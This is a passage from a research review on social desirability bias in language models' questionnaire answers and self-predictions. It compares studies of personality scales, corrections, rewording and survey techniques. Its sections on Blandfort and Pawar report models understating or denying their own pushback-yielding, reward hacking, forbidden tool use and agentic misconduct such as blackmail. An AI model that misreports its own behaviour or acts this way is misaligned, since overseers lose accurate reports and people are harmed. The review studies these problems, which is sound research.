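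### Answers that shift toward the desirable end

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated socially desirable responding in language models in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave several models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items, with a new conversation for each batch. As the batches grew, GPT-4's scores moved toward the desirable end of all five traits. On a five-point scale, conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations.

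Salecha and colleagues think the models recognized that they were taking a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source of five random items more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a test had about the same effect as asking five questions at once. A habit of agreeing can't fully explain the shift, because the shift fell only by about half, to 0.54 standard deviations, when every item was worded so that agreeing meant less of the trait. When batches grew from 1 item to 10, the shift ranged from 0.18 standard deviations in Llama 2 to 1.06 in GPT-4. These differences could change how models rank.

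When GPT-4 was given single items, its five averages lay between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the scale's midpoint of 3. The model may have been noncommittal when it had little context, so these answers are not necessarily the honest ones.

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) considers this explanation for the results of a similar experiment. Four OpenAI models answered health questionnaires as a random member of the public, seeing the items either one at a time or all together. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly more desirable when the items appeared together. The table shows GPT-4o's average scores beside published human averages.

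| Questionnaire | Items shown separately | Items shown together | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–21, higher is worse) | 13.0 | 7.6 | about 3 |
| Depression (0–27, higher is worse) | 13.5 | 7.3 | about 3 |
| Alcohol use (higher is worse) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Lifestyle (0–100, higher is better) | 64.4 | 72.6 | 73.9 |

On three of the four questionnaires, the more desirable answers were also closer to the human average. O'Malley includes the averages only as a rough guide, since they come from particular populations. Even so, a random member of the public is unlikely to have both the moderate anxiety and the moderate depression that GPT-4o's separate answers imply. A shift toward more desirable answers therefore doesn't always make the profile less accurate.

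O'Malley tested models from 2024. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine newer ones from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 personas and answered a Big Five questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, every model's second set of answers was more desirable on every trait. These models evidently know which answers look good, but the experiment doesn't measure how often they give such answers without being told to.

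GPT-5's ordinary answers look favorable. According to *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, it scored about 1.6 human standard deviations above the human average on conscientiousness and about one standard deviation from the average in the desirable direction on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism. It scored slightly below the human average on extraversion. Some of this favorable profile may be accurate, since a chatbot that reliably finishes its tasks could deserve a high conscientiousness score.

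### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

Partialling works on differences between models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest data on these differences in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, values, emotion and well-being, with each item in a separate request. They calculated one summary score per model for each questionnaire and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models.

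The first component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance in the summary scores, and the next for only 12.0 percent. These percentages apply only to the summary scores, one per questionnaire, which leave out much of the variation in the models' individual answers. The first component had an absolute correlation above 0.50 with 32 of the 45 questionnaires, so questionnaires meant to measure very different things largely ranked the models along the same dimension.

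Paulhus's Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding correlated 0.91 with the component in absolute value, but five other questionnaires correlated with it even more strongly, including one on empathy (0.95) and one on mindfulness (0.94). The 0.91 correlation therefore doesn't show that the component measures flattery in particular. Partialling out the empathy score would change a model's profile in much the same way as partialling out the desirability score, though it would not be a correction for desirability.

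Researchers usually score people's answers to the inventory with Paulhus's key, which specifies the desirable answer to each item. Plisiecki and colleagues instead weighted the items by how the models' answers varied together. Their score therefore captures the main way models differ on the inventory, which may or may not be desirability.

The two methods diverge widely on the item "Once I've made up my mind other people can seldom change my opinion." Under Paulhus's key, strong agreement counts as self-deceptive enhancement. Among the models, agreement with this item had a correlation of 0.83 with the component, the strongest positive correlation of any item, and models at the component's positive end were relatively less inclined to endorse desirable statements. This makes sense for chatbots, whose developers want them to accept correction.

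To interpret the component, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate 300 items on six properties, including desirability (how favorably agreement would portray the respondent) and inner life (how much the item concerned experiences such as feelings and sensations). They used the ratings to predict each item's correlation with the component. The standardized coefficient was −0.41 for desirability and +0.23 for inner life, and the other four were indistinguishable from zero. Models at the positive end of the component therefore tended to claim more inner experience and fewer admirable qualities than models at the negative end.

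Together, the six properties explained 22.1 percent of the variation across items. This is separate from how much desirability and inner life explain the differences between models, which the study does not report. The coefficients may be too small. Seven of the ten strongest negative correlations came from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, which normally run from 1 for "very true" to 4 for "very false". If the researchers kept that numbering, a negative correlation on these items means more agreement, which would have blurred the overall pattern.

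Another test supports the role of inner experience. Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as a typical human. A model that doesn't claim to have feelings can still describe a typical person's, so this instruction should reduce disagreement most on items about experience. Overall, the variance between models fell by about 61 percent. The researchers then scored the models' original answers, giving more weight to the items where disagreement fell most, and this score correlated 0.86 with the component. However, the items with the largest reductions also included some about persistence and appearance, and both scores came from the same answers.

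Self-flattery and reluctance to claim feelings can produce the same response. One item that correlated 0.82 with the component reads "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming." Denying this makes a model look good, but the denial is also accurate if the model has no such emotions.

### What partialling would remove

The inventory score correlates at 0.91 with the component, so the two share 83 percent of their variance. The component accounts for 47.1 percent of the total variance in the 45 summary scores, so partialling out the inventory score would remove 39 percent of the total through the component alone. The rest of the inventory score could remove at most 2 percentage points more, because no other component accounts for more than 12.0 percent. The correction would remove about 40 percent of the variance between models overall, and more than half on the empathy questionnaire.

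Much of this is probably not flattery. Removing it could still improve prediction if a model's willingness to claim feelings is unrelated to the behavior being predicted, such as giving in to pushback. The inventory score would then act as a suppressor, and researchers could wrongly conclude that they had removed flattery. But if the developers who take the most care to train their models not to claim feelings also take the most care to train them to stand by correct answers, the correction would discard useful information.

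*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) attributes most differences between models to a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item says, rather than to desirability. In the study, 56 models answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire in which about half the items were reversed. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates more neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates less. Someone who agrees with both is probably responding to the format more than the content. This bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, depending on the trait, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people.

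A model trying to look good would reject the first statement and accept the second, so its self-flattery would look like low neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues point out that desirability would therefore show up as trait differences rather than directional bias. They estimate that self-flattery and real trait differences together account for only 10 to 19 percent of the variation on this questionnaire.

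This is hard to reconcile with a component that reflects desirability and accounts for nearly half the variance, but the scoring method may explain part of the discrepancy. If models differ mainly in how readily they agree, weights based on their own answers will reflect that habit. There are some signs of this in the component, since models at its positive end agreed more that their emotions feel overwhelming, but also that they consider the people they work with to be their friends. A habit of agreeing could explain much of the component's size, but not why desirable items had lower correlations with it than undesirable ones, because the habit would affect both equally.

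The samples also differed. Of the 56 models Meyer and colleagues tested, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Across all their instruments with enough reversed items, the directional bias was about half as large in the ten proprietary models (0.23) as in the open ones (0.48). Social desirability may therefore account for more of the differences among the large commercial models that most people use.

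Rescoring the inventory with Paulhus's own key would help show whether the correlation of 0.91 comes from a habit of agreeing. Half of the inventory's items are reversed, so that habit would largely cancel out. Plisiecki and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could do the rescoring without questioning any models again.

### Giving human desirability scales to models

Even with the right key, many items on these scales make little sense for a chatbot. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) dropped 17 of the 33 Marlowe-Crowne items because those items described emotions, thoughts or real-world interactions that don't apply to language models. If all the items were equally good, cutting a 33-item scale with a reliability of 0.90 to 16 items would lower its reliability to about 0.81. By the earlier calculations,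 even a reliability of 0.90 can leave a very noisy corrected score when desirability and self-reports overlap heavily.

Malberg and colleagues used the remaining items to test whether models answer differently when their answers will be public. They told each model either that its answers would stay confidential or that they would be public and traceable to it. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values mean more desirable answers in public, GPT-4o scored only 0.09. This doesn't show that GPT-4o answers honestly, since it could give equally flattering answers in both conditions or disregard the promise of confidentiality.

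The items that do apply to models can be too close to the behavior researchers want to predict, as the item about obeying laws was to the cheating task. For example, "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake" is a Marlowe-Crowne item, but it would also fit in a questionnaire about how a model handles correction.

Other items, like the one about littering, give models credit for virtues that take them no effort. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 scored high on impression management and low on self-deception compared with human norms, and suggests that OpenAI's safety efforts may explain the high score. But a perfectly honest chatbot could also score high on impression management.

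The same study tried a questionnaire that detects exaggeration by asking about terms that don't exist, such as "choraline". People who want to seem knowledgeable sometimes claim to recognize them. GPT-3.5 made no such mistakes in the first two rounds, so the researchers stopped using the test. The test is useful because the right answers are known, but it can't distinguish between models that all get a perfect score.

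A scale written for models could list virtues that are improbable for them, such as never misunderstanding a request or never stating anything false. Claiming these virtues would be better evidence of exaggeration than claiming never to have littered. Researchers would still have to check that the scores didn't simply reflect capability, because a more capable model does misunderstand fewer requests.

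### Whether models that sound good also behave well

Desirability scales may measure some real virtue in models, as they seem to in people, because training that teaches a model to describe itself as honest and careful may also make it more so. Desirability scores would then predict good behavior, and partialling them out would make predictions worse.

Capability could produce the same pattern. Salecha and colleagues found larger shifts toward desirable answers in larger and more recent models. Plisiecki and colleagues found GPT-5.4 Pro much further toward the desirable end of the component than GPT-5.4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro much further than Gemini 2.5 Flash. If stronger models are also better at recognizing that a user's objection is wrong, desirability scores would predict how steady models are under pushback even if training them to describe themselves did not affect how they behave. Researchers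 could test this by comparing models of similar capability.

The most relevant evidence on behavior comes from Contreras, who found a correlation of 0.18 between human ratings and self-reported Responsiveness, the rough substitute for a desirability score. Adjusting for unreliable measurement raises the correlation only to 0.26. Contreras suggests that training shapes how models describe themselves without making their behavior match, which would count against the substance reading.

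However, a correlation of 0.18 would be enough to make partialling out desirability harmful. Suppose a self-report has a validity of 0.20 and correlates 0.5 with desirability. Partialling then helps only if desirability correlates less than about 0.05 with conduct, and at 0.18 it would lower the validity to about 0.13. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.18 runs from −0.21 to 0.46, so models could fall on either side of that limit. The ratings also cover responses to everyday requests, and a good self-description may mean something different there than when a user is pressing the model to abandon a correct answer.

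A direct test would give the same models a desirability scale and a behavioral test, then correlate the uncorrected scores. Even with all 50 models from the study by Plisiecki and colleagues, a correlation near zero would have a margin of error of almost ±0.3. A sample of that size could detect a strong relation between desirability and behavior, but could not distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from one of 0.18.

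## Experiments that reword the question to remove the flattering bias

Researchers can reduce the flattering bias in models' answers by rewording the question, instead of correcting the answers afterwards. Blandfort and Pawar have come closest to testing whether this improves prediction. They asked models about their own behavior, asked the same models about AI agents in general, and compared both sets of answers with what the models did. Their results show separately how the rewording affected the level of the answers and their rank order.

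### The experiment

The study covers nine behavioral evaluations. Three use questions from the MMLU exam: the pushback test, a count of correct answers, and a reward hacking test that offers the most points for an option the model considers wrong. DiscrimEval compares how often a model decides in favor of people from different demographic groups on matters such as loans, jobs and parole. MASK measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it says without pressure. PropensityBench gives a model a long task with tools and pushes it to use a forbidden one. In two evaluations, the model handles an airline's customer service, and customers demand things the airline's policy forbids. One counts forbidden booking changes, and the other counts transfers to a human colleague. The last evaluation uses Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios, in which a model can blackmail someone, leak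 documents or let a person die.

Each evaluation has several conditions, such as the academic subjects in the pushback test. For each model, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the behavior occurred in each condition and correlated those rates with the model's predictions. If a model gave the same prediction for every condition, they counted the correlation as 0. They collected predictions separately from behavior, which avoids the problem Kocielnik and colleagues found when a questionnaire stayed in the conversation.

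The researchers compared 15 prediction methods on 12 model entries: six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, with reasoning off and with reasoning set to low. They used some conditions to choose the best version of each method, then scored the chosen versions once on the rest. In the pushback test, they used 34 subjects for choosing and 23 for scoring. They discarded 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, nine because the model never showed the behavior and six because the measured rates were too unreliable.

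On the pushback test, Llama-3.3-70B answered 0 for every subject when it was given only a description of the situation and asked about itself. In the paper's worked example, it also answered 0 when asked about a capable AI assistant, so the rewording made no difference. A more informative prompt shows the model each exam question with the user's objection and asks for the probability that it would give in. Averaging these probabilities over each subject's 20 questions produced predictions that correlated 0.20 with Llama's actual rates of giving in. The other models' average rates, which require no answers from Llama, correlated 0.37.

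### Less bias but no less error

The table shows the results across all models and evaluations. A negative bias means understatement, and error is the average absolute difference between predicted and measured rates.

| Information given | Subject of the question | *r* | Bias (percentage points) | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | The model itself | 0.04 | −19 | 25 |
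| Description only | AI agents in general | 0.16 | −7 | 27 |
| Exact test items | The model itself | 0.24 | −9 | 23 |
| Exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 | −2 | 24 |

Asking about AI agents in general removed more than half of the understatement, both with only a description and with the exact items, but the average error did not fall in either case. The generic question also improved the order when only a description was given. With the exact items, the study detected no difference in order. The correlation for self-reports was 0.03 lower than for the generic question, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher.

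Bias can shrink without error falling because overstatements cancel understatements. With only a description, the generic answers were 31 points too high on reward hacking and 35 points too low on PropensityBench. The self-reports on reward hacking were only 2 points too low, so the generic question made the estimated level of reward hacking much less accurate.

Within a single evaluation, too, bias can disappear while the average error stays the same. Suppose a model gives in to pushback in 5, 10 and 15 percent of cases in three subjects. If it predicts 0 percent for each, its bias is −10 points and its average error is 10 points. If it predicts 20, 0 and 10 percent, its bias is 0 but its average error is still 10 points. An unbiased average is of little use to a developer who needs to know how often a model misbehaves if the individual predictions are this far off.

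The change in bias is nevertheless good evidence that models answer in a socially desirable direction. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehavior, answers about "you" were 15 points lower than answers about AI agents in general when models saw only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the items. On the exam, where a high rate is good, answers about "you" were 7 points higher with only the description and 2 points higher with the items. If models simply gave lower numbers whenever they were asked about "you", these answers would have been lower too. The two questions produced nearly the same level on DiscrimEval, where the score is a difference between groups and neither direction is flattering.

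Transfers to a human colleague fit this explanation less well. Blandfort and Pawar don't count them as misbehavior, but self-reports with only a description were still 27 points lower than the generic answers. Models may treat a transfer as an admission of failure, or they may answer a question about "you" by describing how they are supposed to act.

Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 predictions before scoring the test conditions. Nine held, one held partly and three failed. Two of the nine are relevant here. Self-reports were not too high on average in any of the eight evaluations the plan covered, and with the items shown, the self-report's correlation did not exceed the generic question's by 0.05 or more. They added the comparison of bias between the two questions only after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory.

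They also expected to show that frontier models' self-reports were no better than smaller models', but the data were too imprecise. On the four evaluations used for this comparison, the frontier models' correlations were 0.02 higher (interval −0.12 to 0.17).

### Where the generic question helped

The averages hide large differences between evaluations. This table gives the results when models saw the exact items or, in the longer tasks, the opening situation.

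| Evaluation | *r*, model itself | *r*, AI agents in general | Bias, model itself | Bias, AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | 0.37 | 0.43 | −9 | −1 |
| Reward hacking | 0.29 | 0.38 | −21 | −16 |
| Exam accuracy | 0.43 | 0.40 | 7 | 5 |
| DiscrimEval | 0.26 | 0.26 | −3 | −3 |
| MASK | 0.20 | 0.37 | 15 | 28 |
| PropensityBench | 0.06 | 0.43 | −29 | −19 |
| Airline policy violations | 0.11 | −0.09 | −1 | 6 |
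| Airline transfers | 0.22 | 0.02 | −17 | −12 |
| Agentic misalignment | 0.18 | 0.27 | −33 | −18 |

The strongest evidence for rewording comes from PropensityBench. When asked about themselves with only a description, every model gave the same denial for every condition, so the correlation was 0. Asking the generic question raised it to 0.26 with a description and 0.43 with the items. The models could evidently predict, to some extent, which situations lead AI agents to misuse tools, but their answers about themselves did not reflect this. The level of the answers improved less. Generic answers were still 35 points too low with a description and 19 points too low with the items.

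PropensityBench accounts for the generic question's whole advantage when models saw the items. Across the other eight evaluations, weighted equally, the average correlation is 0.26 for both questions. The gain on PropensityBench is also imprecise, because it comes from nine model entries with ten conditions each. The airline results, where the generic question did worse, come from only seven conditions per model. When models saw only a description, the benefit is more widespread. Without PropensityBench, the average correlation is then about 0.05 for self-reports and 0.14 for the generic question.

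Blandfort and Pawar also made the questions more incriminating by adding a full explanation of how each test worked, without showing any items. For reward hacking, they stated that the behavior was choosing a wrong answer for points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for itself fell from 75 percent to 0, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44 to 8. On PropensityBench, five of six models still answered exactly 0 for every condition. The explanation improved prediction only for exam accuracy, which is also the only one of the five evaluations in this comparison where a high score isn't embarrassing.

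### Why the generic answer is not a corrected self-report

Blandfort and Pawar call the generic question an equally accurate replacement for the self-report rather than a debiased copy of it. If the generic question only removed flattery, the two sets of answers should rank situations in much the same way. In a follow-up with six smaller models that saw the exact items, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.35. On individual pushback questions, the correlation between the answers was 0.23.

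This argument has a gap, because removing a distortion that varies between situations would also change the ranking. But the new ranking should then be more accurate, and with the exact items there was no detectable improvement.

The two wordings produce different kinds of answers as well as different rankings. When a model is asked what it would do, it often states a policy, such as "I would not", and gives 0, but when asked about a typical assistant, it estimates a frequency. On one pushback item, a model reasoned that a typical assistant would "heavily weight the user's confidence" and predicted that it would give in every time. Across the paired items, the self-report was 0 and the generic answer was above 0 in 27 percent of cases, while the reverse was true in 3 percent.

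The benefit of the generic question also depends on the wording around it. The original prompts describe the situation as happening to "you" before asking about other agents. In the follow-up, changing only the subject of the final question raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.19 when models saw a description (the interval for the difference was 0.01 to 0.16). When the researchers also rewrote the description in the third person, the correlations were 0.07 for the model itself and 0.06 for a typical assistant. They found no general advantage in removing "you" from the whole prompt.

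Some of the gain from 0.11 to 0.19 comes from fewer constant answers, which count as a correlation of 0. Self-reports were constant in 29 percent of combinations of model and evaluation, and generic answers in 12 percent. By a rough calculation, this difference explains about a third of the gain. The rest suggests that the generic answers were also somewhat more informative.

These data give a hint of what partialling would do. The gap between a model's answer about itself and its answer about AI agents in general is a rough measure of how much flattery each situation attracts. An analyst could use this gap as a desirability score and partial it out of the self-report. If the two sets of answers vary by the same amount, the multiplier *b* is exactly one half. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, this gives:

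corrected self-report = self-report − ½ × (self-report − generic answer) = ½ × (self-report + generic answer)

Here the correction amounts to averaging the two answers. Blandfort and Pawar calculated this average for another purpose, using the conditions they had set aside for choosing methods. With a description, the average correlated 0.16 with behavior, compared with 0.14 for the generic answers alone. With the items, the figures were 0.31 and 0.30. Partialling out the gap would therefore have predicted behavior only slightly better than replacing the self-report with the generic answer.

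The assumption of equal variation favors the correction. It fails for a model that answers 0 about itself in every condition, and partialling can't improve that model's predictions. A better measure of desirability, such as people's ratings of how bad each behavior looks, might also give a different result. Still, this is the closest existing results come to showing how partialling affects a model's predictions.

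A model might give a lower answer about itself because it does behave better than other models in that situation, so the gap could contain real self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar checked whether the gap correlated with the difference between a model's behavior and the average of the others. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.05 across four versions of the questions, and all the intervals included zero. Subtracting the gap would therefore probably discard little self-knowledge, whereas correcting with an ordinary desirability scale can discard it if the scale measures real virtues.

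### Techniques borrowed from surveys

Survey researchers also use list experiments to make an embarrassing answer easier to give. Half of the respondents see a list of harmless statements, and the other half see the same list with a sensitive statement added. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the average count is 2.0 for the short list and 2.3 for the long one, about 30 percent of respondents agree with the sensitive statement, assuming that its presence doesn't change their answers to the harmless ones.

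*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 how many statements on a list they agreed with, running each list 100 times. The sensitive statements said that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination and a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified. Claude agreed with none of the four when asked directly, but its count rose when any of them was added to the list. Gemini directly approved only of surveillance, but its count also rose for all four. GPT-5 approved only of surveillance under both methods. Adding the false statement that the Sun rises in the west had no detectable effect on any model's count, so the models were not just giving higher counts for longer lists.

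However, the design conceals little. The four harmless statements were two obvious truths, such as that dolphins are mammals, and two obvious falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat. If a model gets these right and reports a count of 3, it must have agreed with the sensitive statement. Claude's answers may also have changed for another reason. For example, it may have treated "can sometimes be justified" as one more factual claim to check. Chupilkin measured approval rather than conduct, so the results can't show whether the list answers predict conduct.

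Blandfort and Pawar did test whether list answers correlated with behavior, using six models and four evaluations. The correlation was 0.00 (interval −0.09 to 0.10). They used about half of all their prediction queries on this method before dropping it. The two studies are compatible, because a list can increase the misbehavior a model reports without improving how well its answers rank the situations where it misbehaves.

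Randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects respondents by adding chance to their answers. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) describes the general form. A respondent who has the sensitive attribute says yes with probability π₁, and one who doesn't have it says yes with a lower probability π₀. Nobody can tell what a particular yes means, but the researcher can work out the total:

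share with the attribute = (share who said yes − π₀) / (π₁ − π₀)

For example, each person might flip a coin in private, answer truthfully if it lands heads, and let a second flip decide between yes and no if it lands tails. The probability of a yes is then π₀ = 0.25 for people without the attribute and π₁ = 0.75 for people with it. If 35 percent of all respondents say yes, about 20 percent have the attribute.

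With language models, randomized response produced a correlation of 0.47 on the pushback test, but only for one model. Blandfort and Pawar first had to learn from other subjects whether a higher answer from this model meant it gave in more or less. The correlation came from how often the model chose the evasive answer, not from honest admissions. The method is safe for people because their coin flip is private, and a model probably has nothing like a private coin.

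Promising models anonymity did not change their denials. Informal language sometimes did, but the changes were rarely useful. Llama 4 Maverick denied any misbehavior in all 23 PropensityBench conditions used during method selection. When the prompt used slang and reassured it that models do this all the time, it gave nonzero answers in nine of them, and its answers across the 23 conditions correlated 0.47 with its behavior. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but with only 23 conditions the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Other models given the same prompt either denied misbehavior or gave noisy answers. On the pushback test, none of the informal versions produced a positive correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's answers and its behavior.

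Blandfort and Pawar also discouraged answers of 0 and gave the models typical rates as a reference point. Pushing models towards more nonzero answers consistently lowered the correlations. Higher answers may correct the average, but if the model has no information about which situations are worse, the new numbers only add noise to the ranking.

In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested similar changes on models imitating people. They gave three models the profiles of respondents to an American political survey and compared the models' answers with the real ones. On average, all three chose socially desirable answers too often. Asking neutrally what "this respondent" would think reduced the average gap between the model's answers and the real ones from 0.31 to 0.25 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.20 to 0.15 in GPT-4.1-mini, on a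 scale where 1 is the maximum. In Llama-3.1-70B the gap grew from 0.18 to 0.22. Only the reduction in Llama-3.1-8B was clearly distinguishable from zero across the survey items.

A preamble that promised no judgment and asked for honest answers widened GPT-4.1-mini's gap by about a third. Chapala and colleagues tested wording partly because they think desirability scales and similar statistical adjustments do not transfer cleanly to language models. Their study bears less directly on self-report, because the models were predicting other people's opinions rather than reporting their own conduct. The socially desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on every item that had a desirable direction, so some of the gap may reflect politics.

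### Ignorance or misreporting

Rewording a question can only uncover information that the model has. For some behaviors, there was plenty a model could in principle have known about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that as much as 97 percent of the reliable variation in airline policy violations was specific to each model, yet self-reports from a description correlated only 0.01 with that model-specific variation. For exam accuracy, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, the model-specific share was about 4 percent.

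To test whether a model's answers describe that model in particular, the researchers compared them with the behavior of every model. When models saw the exact items, their answers correlated 0.27 with their own behavior and 0.25 with that of other models. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24), partly because averaging cancels individual errors. The answers seem to contain some information about how AI assistants behave in general, but little about how individual models differ.

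Flattery doesn't fully explain the denials either. When six models answered questions about one another by name, all of them denied misbehavior on PropensityBench for every model named, including competitors. A bias toward flattering itself wouldn't obviously lead a model to deny a competitor's misbehavior. The models may instead treat a question about any particular assistant as a question about what a good assistant should do.

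Models also make errors that have nothing to do with looking good. Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its solution to a programming problem was to use certain built-in functions. It answered 92 percent, but only one of five solutions used them. No desirability correction could have fixed this error, though the researchers chose the example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

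Training can make a model better at predicting its own responses without making its self-reports much more consistent with its behavior across situations. After Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict features of its own responses to single prompts, its accuracy on new kinds of prompts rose from 46 to 74 percent. The average correlation between its self-reports and its behavior across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

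Models may still be misreporting. Their lower answers about "you" and stronger denials when asked explicitly suggest that they don't report everything they could predict. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a consistent false report, an invented answer and a sincere belief learned from texts about AI can look the same from outside. They propose checking the internals of an open model for signs that it represents its own rates of misbehavior. Better questions might bring out that information if it exists, but otherwise rewording can at best improve a general forecast about AI assistants.

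The study has no known independent replication or published critique. The benchmark by Zeng and colleagues partly supports it. The benchmark covers 18 models and scores them against a simple rule based only on the overall pattern of a model's behavior. This comparison is needed because a model whose answer changes in 5 percent of cases would be right 95 percent of the time if it always predicted no change. Current models beat the rule to a limited extent, and training improved their predictions, but the gains did not consistently reflect special access to their own workings. Zeng and colleagues did not compare questions about the model with questions about AI agents in general, so that result still depends on a single study, whose code, measurements and predictions are public. Other researchers could use them to test a statistical correction directly.

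## Question formats that make desirable answering harder

Forced-choice questionnaires and neutrally worded statements are meant to prevent flattering answers rather than correct for them afterwards. Most studies of these formats measure how much the formats reduce distortion, but less distortion doesn't by itself mean that the answers predict behavior better.

### How well forced choice resists faking

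In a forced-choice questionnaire, respondents choose between equally desirable statements, so they can't look better just by agreeing with everything admirable. This format is harder to score than ratings. If every choice gives a point to one trait at the expense of another, everyone ends up with the same total, and a person who is both more diligent and more sociable than a colleague may get the same scores. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They show which of a person's traits are strongest, but not how people rank on any one trait, which is what an employer needs to know. Quasi-ipsative questionnaires loosen the trade-off, so a high score on one trait doesn't necessarily lower the others.

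*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) pooled studies that compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes and high-stakes settings. The average inflation was only 0.06 standard deviations. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, Martínez and Salgado object that one study of more than 120,000 people largely determined this result. Its low-stakes group took the questionnaire alongside the tests for a real selection process, and nobody told them that it was only for research. They may have been faking too, which would make the inflation look smaller than it was.

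Martínez and Salgado's meta-analysis covers 82 samples. The table compares their results for job applicants with averages from earlier meta-analyses of rating scales. Each number is the inflation in standard deviations, and a negative number means applicants scored lower than the comparison group.

| Trait | Rating scales | Ipsative forced choice | Quasi-ipsative forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
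| Emotional stability | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Openness | 0.31 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The low average inflation for ipsative questionnaires is partly a result of how they are scored. Applicants who raise their conscientiousness score must lower another score, so the average inflation across traits stays near zero even if everyone fakes.

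Quasi-ipsative questionnaires reduced inflation on most traits but hardly at all on conscientiousness, the trait employers have most reason to care about. Cao and Drasgow also found more inflation on traits relevant to the job. This is probably because two statements can be equally desirable in general but not for a particular job. Someone applying to be a bookkeeper can guess that "I check my work twice" is a better answer than "I have a vivid imagination".

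### Whether forced choice predicts better

Speer and colleagues found in matched samples that faking lowers the validity of personality scores, so a format that prevented faking could improve prediction noticeably. An earlier meta-analysis, *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023), tested this more directly. It included only studies that measured the same traits with both forced-choice items and ratings. Faking raised forced-choice scores by 0.41 standard deviations and ratings by 0.75. The two formats had similar validity overall, but forced choice had higher validity when people were faking, as one would expect if it protects validity by limiting distortion.

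Salgado and Táuriz's 2014 meta-analysis examined how well forced-choice questionnaires predict job performance. According to Martínez and Salgado, the meta-analyses on this question found that quasi-ipsative questionnaires predicted performance better than both rating scales and other forced-choice formats, and that conscientiousness was their best predictor. It is unclear whether resistance to faking explains this advantage. Among job applicants, quasi-ipsative conscientiousness scores were inflated about as much as rating-scale scores. The quasi-ipsative scores could still have ranked applicants more accurately, but the advantage may also come from differences in content or scoring.

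In the most detailed experiment, reported in *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*, Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 652 American online workers to rate statements or to choose between two similarly desirable statements. Some participants answered both honestly and under instructions to make a good impression, while others had only a subtle incentive to look good. The paired format substantially reduced inflation, although people still seemed to fake selectively on work-related traits. When participants faked, it predicted the criteria no better than ratings did.

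Huber and colleagues suggest that faking had artificially raised the validity of the ratings while making them worse measures of personality. Their criteria make this plausible. Participants reported their own grades and their helpful and harmful behavior at work, so people who flattered themselves on the questionnaire may have done the same in these reports. Another criterion was a test of managing emotions, and people who do well on it may also be good at guessing which answers look best. Forced choice could then have removed the correlation due to faking and kept more of the correlation due to personality, with no visible gain in validity.

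The human evidence moderately supports the idea that forced choice preserves some of the validity that faking would otherwise remove, and it is more encouraging than the evidence for partialling. Huber and colleagues think correction failed in the 1999 study by Ellingson and colleagues because extreme faking had left almost no information about personality to recover. A different format might collect that information.

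### Neutral wording

Another way to discourage flattering answers is to keep the rating scale but reword the statements so they sound less good or bad. Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, imagine two equally extraverted people. One considers only what a statement describes, while the other also considers how admirable it sounds. The two would answer a flattering statement differently but give the same answer to a neutral one.

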